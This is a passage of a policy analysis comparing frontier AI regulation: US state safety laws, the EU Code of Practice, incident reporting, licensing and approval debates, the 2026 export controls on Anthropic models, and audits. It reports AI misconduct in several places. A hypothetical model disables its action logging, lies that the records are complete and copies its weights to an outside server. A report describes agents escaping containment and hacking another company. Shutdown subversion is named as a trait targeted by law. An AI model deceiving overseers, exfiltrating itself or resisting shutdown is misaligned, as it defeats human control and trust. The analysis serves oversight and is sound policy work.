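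In Illinois, the duty to publish release reports appears to begin with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* includes these reports in a list of duties that begins with the date 1 January 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly attached that date only to the framework and the yearly outside audit. For a year, a large developer will therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires one.

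In the EU, the company sends the equivalent document, the Model Report, to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The company has to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The report also includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the scores. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends its reasons for proceeding.

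In the EU, the public sees much less than the regulator does. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. Under the state laws, the whole framework is public except for redactions, which the company has to explain, but no agency automatically receives the unredacted text. The state laws therefore give more information to journalists, researchers and competitors, while the EU gives far more to its regulator. A legislator could require both kinds of disclosure, since a company can publish a summary of the results and still send the full version to an agency in confidence.

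Large frontier developers send the state only summaries of risk for models in internal use, by default every three months. California lets the company change that schedule on its own, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made the risk assessments themselves public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries.

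### Reporting incidents

The state laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and recognise four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

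Only the last kind warns officials before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, none of these laws would require the company to report it until somebody was hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe. By then the copy could be anywhere. Legislators may have wanted to spare companies from reporting every suspicious login, but they could have done that by limiting the duty to the actual loss of weights.

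California requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the company knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. (The Illinois act sets the limit at 72 hours, although CSIS gives it as 15 days.) The New York and Illinois wording gives a company less room to delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

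The EU's list is longer, and its deadlines depend on the harm. Under the Code, they run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
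| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than for a stolen file, probably because a quick warning can still limit the damage from a theft or a failing power grid, whereas it may take days to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death. A company also has to report when it only suspects a causal link, if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

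Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives companies some leeway over what counts as serious. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not help, because it covers high-risk AI systems and leaves out the separate duty on model providers. Companies could report too much or too little depending on how cautious they are, and for a while the AI Office might not be able to tell which they were doing.

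Companies may also hesitate to report because they fear a penalty. The Code therefore states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with data-breach notices under EU privacy law, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

### A model that copies itself out during testing

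Suppose a large Californian developer that also operates in New York and Illinois is testing a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It plans to sell the model in Europe, has notified the Commission and signed the Code. In a routine test, staff ask the model to repair software in an isolated environment. The model switches off the program that records its actions, tells the staff that the records are complete, and copies its weights to a rented server outside the company. Staff find the copy at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 and delete it that afternoon, and nobody is hurt.

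This counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including testing. In the states, the company has to report if the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and it could argue that a model too weak to hurt 50 people does not qualify. The table assumes that it does. The last two columns change one fact each:

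| Report to | The incident as described | The test was designed to bring out this deception | A human thief took the weights instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | By Saturday 6 March | By Saturday 6 March | By Saturday 6 March |
| California Office of Emergency Services | By Tuesday 16 March | No duty | No duty unless serious harm follows |
| New York Department of Financial Services | By 10:00 on Thursday 4 March | No duty | No duty unless serious harm follows |
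| Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | By 10:00 on Thursday 4 March | No duty | No duty unless serious harm follows |

The exception for deliberate tests makes sense when the model only attempts to escape, because companies would run fewer such tests if they had to report every attempt. It makes much less sense when the model's weights actually leave the company's systems.

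The first report to the AI Office has to cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of the model's involvement. The company also says what it has done and what it recommends officials do. It sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. The states require little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The company may send more later but does not have to. New York's office can make rules that require further information after an incident.

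If somebody had made a second copy before staff deleted the first, and used it in an attack that killed a hospital patient, new deadlines would begin. The company would have ten days from learning of its model's role to report the death to the AI Office. The states' theft category would now apply too, as would the 24-hour rule if more patients were in danger.

The public might not learn of an incident for months, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised yearly summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so an incident in March 2027 would appear in the second, ten months later. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and those of Illinois in 2029. With so few developers, officials will find it difficult to write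 a summary that is both informative and truly anonymous.

### Keeping the plan up to date

The state laws require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The laws do not forbid changes that weaken the framework. A company could apparently drop an inconvenient commitment just before releasing a model and publish the change and its justification up to 30 days later, though a court might not accept that an unpublished version had replaced the published one. Requiring developers to publish a change before relying on it would remove this doubt.

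Under the Code, a company reviews its framework every 12 months, or sooner if an incident or a new development method gives it reason to think the framework no longer works. The framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", so the company has less freedom to weaken it. The company updates the Model Report when the case for acceptable risk no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. If a planned change to a model undermines that case, the company must reassess the risks before releasing the changed version. These rules suit models that gain new tools and training after release much better than an annual review does.

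### A plan the company writes for itself

The argument for letting companies write their own plans is that nobody yet knows the best way to make these models safe. Samwald and colleagues, who wrote the more prescriptive regime, call the choice of methods "an evolving challenge". A test written into law this year might be useless next year, and companies required to run it would have less time for better ones. Companies also differ in how they release models and who uses them. If they publish their plans, outsiders can compare them, and legislators can later make the best practices compulsory.

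Vague standards make it hard for a company to know whether it is complying. It can more easily check whether it has done what it promised than predict whether officials will consider a risk unreasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk instead of defining such a risk.

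Critics reply that a weak plan is easy to keep. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the law a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. A company can be fined if it promises to delay every release until two outside teams have tested the model and then breaks that promise, but it can hardly break a promise of "appropriate testing". The state laws therefore give companies a reason to promise less, and the most careful company takes on the most legal risk. In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no provision of the law requires due care.

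Some evidence indicates that voluntary practice was weak in places. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The index measures what companies reported, so some may have done more than they disclosed. Still, the finding suggests that a company may omit something important when practice is voluntary.

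Supporters of the state laws answer that a company cannot publish an empty framework, because it has to address all ten topics and can face a penalty if the document does not comply. They add that the company may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, and that researchers and customers can compare the published frameworks to see which company has promised the least. This last argument is the weakest, because most victims of a catastrophe would be neither customers nor investors. Someone who buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay more for better protection against biological weapons.

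The leading developers also sell in Europe and have to meet the EU's standard there. If a company writes one framework for both markets and publishes it in California, the state can hold it to commitments it made to satisfy the AI Office. But the company doesn't have to use the same document. The Code requires only a public summary, so the company could keep its detailed commitments in the European version and publish a vaguer one in California.

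The EU's legal standard only partly solves the problem, since companies still define acceptable risk themselves. Its value depends on whether the AI Office is willing and able to reject a poor definition. But it gives officials grounds to object to a plan even when the company has followed it faithfully. An attorney general in one of the three states has no such grounds if the plan covers every topic and the company has told the truth about it.

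States could strengthen their laws without locking in today's methods by following the Code's security rules, which set an objective, name an accepted method and let the company use another that works as well. States could take this approach on matters where experts largely agree, such as encrypting weights and controlling who can copy them, and could require companies to report any theft of a frontier model's weights. Tests for dangerous capabilities are changing too quickly for this approach, so the company's own plan is probably still the better starting point for them.

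## Requiring approval, licences or a halt

The duties to plan, disclose and report do not make a developer wait for anyone's permission. A company that has filed its reports can train and release a model on its own judgement, and officials usually get to object only afterwards. Legislators who think this too risky can choose among five stronger instruments. Each needs the regulator to know something different:

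| Instrument | When it applies | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | Before a large training run | Whether the company can contain a model that does not exist yet |
| Approval before release | After training | Whether the finished model and its safeguards are safe enough |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | For as long as anyone runs the model | Where every copy is, and who depends on it |
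| Cap on development | Throughout | How much computing each developer uses, or how capable its models have become |
| Ban | Throughout | Where the forbidden ability begins, and whether anyone is close to it |

According to CSIS, OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. Officials deciding on a training licence have to judge the company because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. They could assess fairly well whether the company would keep the model's weights secure, but they would mostly be guessing about what the model will be able to do.

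A company can easily meet a shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047 if it runs every copy of its model on servers it controls, but it cannot once other people have downloaded the weights. CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### The case for acting before release

A fine cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because anybody can keep a copy once a company publishes them. Even when a model stays on the company's servers, an attacker can use it before staff notice. The worst harms would also cost more than any developer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies less than it should.

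Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter in September in which a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition wants independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

Internal deployment matters here because a model can cause harm before its public release. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise that summer and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Requiring approval only before public release would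 not have prevented this. To prevent such accidents, officials would need a say over testing and internal use, when they have less evidence to go on.

### From voluntary review to an export order

The Trump administration came close to requiring approval in the spring of 2026, when the White House briefly considered a compulsory review after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who wanted companies to release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

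By May the planned executive order was purely voluntary, but it still met resistance. The White House invited the heads of five companies to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after some last-minute telephone calls (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The law firm Jones Walker says the caller was David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Trump explained that the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China".

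On 2 June Trump signed a version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

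The drafters had cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Jones Walker takes this as a sign that they saw the review more as a burden on competitiveness than as a safeguard, and adds that the scheme lacks "the ability to say no". Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, so the partners could have it to themselves indefinitely.

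The order also rules out reading "this section" as authority for compulsory licensing. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) omits the limiting words, so the promise sounds broader than it is. The clause does not stop the government from requiring a licence under another law, and the government did so ten days later.

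On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which was for general use, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. Officials learned of the researchers' report.

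The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

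On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations while Anthropic continued to negotiate wider access. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports Lutnick's public explanation that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which another developer could hardly use as a standard for its own model.

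The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown reports that the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also advised companies that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, but because the department has lifted the controls, a court may never rule on whether it could impose them.

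The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. So for part of June, Anthropic and OpenAI needed something close to official approval to release their best models, although Congress had passed no law requiring it and no agency had published a test for them to pass.

### No accepted test of safety

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government drew the opposite conclusion from the same finding. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. This account comes from the company under investigation, and the government has not published its side. But Anthropic is probably right that a rule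 against any bypass would stop all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant.

Any more lenient rule needs a scale of severity, and the industry has no agreed one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
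- how little effort an attacker needs to make it work;
- how easily someone could find it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. But a regulator should be careful with the first, because it compares a model with what is already available, so each release raises the baseline for the next. Each model in a series could pass by adding only a little danger, even if the last was far more dangerous than anything officials would have accepted at the start.

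The lack of an accepted test is a strong objection to making companies prove that a model is safe, as Hassett seemed to have in mind. It is a weaker objection to letting officials refuse release on stated grounds. Officials do not need a complete theory of safety to stop a company that has skipped required tests, or whose safeguards fail against a simple method that unlocks a wide range of attacks. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

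Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty about a model's dangers. A disclosure law lets a company release a model whose dangers nobody understands, while an approval law would make the company wait, along with customers who could have used the model safely. The June order had this effect on defenders too, since Anthropic's security partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

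### Whom a licence would protect

Sacks said in October 2025 that Anthropic's safety advocacy was "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules for their own benefit, and licensing is an obvious way to do it. Large companies can afford the lawyers and testers, but the delay may matter more than the expense. During a 90-day review, an established developer can keep selling its previous model, while a newcomer with a single model earns nothing.

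A high compute threshold would spare most small firms. But after Kaplan's disclosure, a licensing scheme that aimed to cover all the leading models would need a lower threshold and would reach smaller companies. Legislators could instead limit the harm to those companies by setting a deadline, after which a company may release its model unless officials have given reasons to refuse. That would help newcomers, though a regulator with few staff might run out of time and let dangerous models through.

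Favouritism is a further danger, as the events of June suggest. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that officials were singling it out. The government kept the letter and its reasons secret, so outsiders could not tell whether this was true. Favouritism could also affect the choice of trusted partners, since early access could be valuable to those chosen. In August five Democratic senators pressed the administration about what the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) called its "opaque standards" for judging models. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the problem, but the United States currently has neither.

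### Proposals in Congress

Several bills would give federal officials firmer powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). After the OpenAI hack, House members proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that combined a power to block releases with a duty of care and pre-emption of state laws.

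Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim tried to force a vote on a different bill in the autumn of 2026. Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that it would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before public release. This would make the access in Trump's June order compulsory. Sharing a model is different from getting approval for it, and the bill's effect would depend on what the board could do after finding a problem.

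Senator Mark Warner had published a bill in July that would also create a risk board. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The definition has no compute threshold, so a small but dangerous model could count, though the bill would share the usual drawbacks of capability tests.

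The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, goes much further but has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

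The official summary of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition is very wide, because current models already match skilled people at many kinds of programming and mathematics. The bill would leave the agency or a court to decide how many more tasks make a broad range.

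The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the Reason article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Sanders's office cites the ability to subvert shutdown commands as an example. A precursor test is easier to apply than a definition of superintelligence, because an inspector can look for a specific behaviour. But according to the official summary, the agency would supervise companies in removing that same ability, along with others such as unauthorised cyberattacks. If having the trait is itself a crime, companies have a reason not to look for it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. If they only have to remove it, they can report the finding and retrain the model, although officials would then have to check that the ability was gone. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority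 for the next Congress.

### Enforcing a ban, and a voluntary delay

A cap or ban also has to apply to developers who hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would require official approval before training, and two would license developers or users. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if dangerous models need less computing in future. Inspectors can cut the power to a data centre they know about, and only a handful of companies make advanced chips.

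Hidden chips are harder to find when a ban has to cover smaller amounts of computing. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and has traced most of the other chips to an owner. Satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations and about a month to perform 10^25. If better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, a ban that inspectors could enforce today might be unenforceable within a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that hidden chips are mainly a problem at the start of an agreement, provided that inspectors track every new chip afterwards. This is a good reason for governments to register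 chips now, even if they have no plans for a ban.

A company can also halt development without a legal requirement. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to halt or delay development if their models outpaced their safeguards, and complains that none has done much to act on that promise. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

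In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate leaves out the benefit of using the time to secure the company's model weights, which could be worth more than the postponement. A joint pause by the leading companies would delay these capabilities longer but might breach competition law. A pause imposed by Congress would avoid that problem and bind every US developer, but to stop progress it would also have to restrict smaller experiments, which are the hardest for inspectors to find.

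## Checking what a developer says

A regulator can enforce a disclosure duty, a licence or a pause only if it can find out what the developer is doing. The developer holds the model, the logs of how staff use it and the test results, and it decides which tests to run. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rely on public documents and products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

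Ways of checking a developer's claims range from reading its documents to putting staff in its offices. The more intrusive ones generally reveal more, but several of them work only as long as the developer agrees to them.

### Reading what the company publishes

A defensible public statement can still give a careful reader the wrong impression if it sounds more certain than the analysis behind it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was speeding up the company's own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private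 version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

A company can also publish its reasoning without giving strong evidence for its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the matching section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

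Some seemingly technical choices in these reports are judgements about which mistake is worse. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another company could count refusals as failures, which would make a model that behaved the same way look much safer. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where such choices arise, and to have companies explain each choice. This would make reports easier to compare, but officials would still have to take the underlying results on trust.

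### Dialogue, requests and testing in the EU

The AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues with model providers "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It has held them since August 2025, when the providers' duties began, and planned to continue or intensify them after gaining its enforcement powers a year later. Dialogue suits a field without settled methods because officials can ask why a company chose a test and suggest a better one before anyone has broken a rule. But the public doesn't see these discussions, and the company decides how much to explain.

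If dialogue is not enough, the office can use formal powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as an escalating sequence:

1. **Information (Article 91).** The office can require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other compliance material.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or the office's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts from the panel. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.
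3. **Measures (Article 93).** If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses information or access, or gives incomplete or misleading answers. Before requesting access or measures, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

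Suppose a company reports that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. The office asks for the test records under Article 91 and learns that the testers used a version that refuses most biology questions. It then gets access under Article 92 to a version with fewer safeguards, and its experts find that this version gives real help. The company offers to strengthen its filters and repeat the tests with outside evaluators. The Commission makes that promise binding under Article 93, without having to prove that the original report broke the law.

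The sequence works well when officials already know what to ask about, but less well for events inside a company that nobody outside suspects. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The office did not yet have its formal powers then, but even if it had, Article 91 would have helped only after somebody had a reason to send a request.

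Routine requests for information could partly fill this gap. Christoph suggests asking every company that has signed the Code of Practice to show how it is keeping its commitments, which would reveal problems before they become normal practice. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed, the best known being Meta, can expect more requests and have to give more detail. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

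None of the three US state laws has officials test models themselves. Government testing in the United States and Britain relies mostly on agreements with the companies, and the companies can make exceptions. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to it, days before promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

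The AI Office can insist on access but has few people to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks also asked for 160 staff in an open letter. AI Founders expects the office to act mainly on complaints until it grows. Hiring may be slow, because few people outside the companies know how to evaluate these models. METR, which assesses several of the developers, also gives the office technical assistance.

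### The Illinois audit

An outside audit lets a state check companies without building its own expert agency. Levi and colleagues explain that from 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit it. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to hire one. For example, a frontier developer whose annual revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would need an auditor by about 1 April 2029.

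The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm would probably have to bring in specialists, while a research group like METR might need help with formal auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia to fill such gaps.

The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. If it has not, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep it compliant. For instance, if the framework requires a security test before each release, an auditor might check whether anyone has the authority to stop a release when the test is late.

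Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

Levi and colleagues mention no minimum level of access for the auditor and no specific test of independence. If the audit contract settles both, the audited company will have a lot of influence over them because it chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to what the audit is meant to establish. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

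To keep auditors independent, they want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Illinois officials could adopt some of these measures as guidance before 2028, if the act lets them.

### Compliance with a weak plan

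A safety framework might allow a release if the model scores below 80% on a published set of biology questions. If an auditor confirms that staff ran the test, that the model scored 74% and that the right executive signed the form, the company has followed its framework. But the questions may be a poor test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. An audit of compliance does not show that the framework is adequate, and an auditor who answers only the question in the Illinois act could pass this company.

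In practice, the two questions overlap. The state laws forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may have to consider whether a company's evidence supports its claims. Whether a company has crossed one of its own thresholds is a compliance question, but answering it can require judgement that a checklist can't provide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

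Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do more than Illinois requires. Auditors would verify a company's claims and also compare its practices with its policies, the law and the industry's best practice, using measures the auditors choose. The comparison with best practice would let an auditor criticise the biology test in the example, but only if the industry has a respectable standard. Developers have a large say in what that standard is.

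Their paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current outside assessment, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
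| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Illinois requirements, as Levi and colleagues describe them, could produce an audit at either of the first two levels. A company determined to deceive its auditor might succeed at either level. The published report should therefore state the audit's level, or readers may assume that "independently audited" means more than it does.

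Brundage and colleagues also warn that an annual audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose combining periodic audits of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of the rest. They also want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

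### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared this to how regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving such access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR placed six people in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

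METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of how much deep access can achieve. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and internal AI use. They neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

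Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the method:

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
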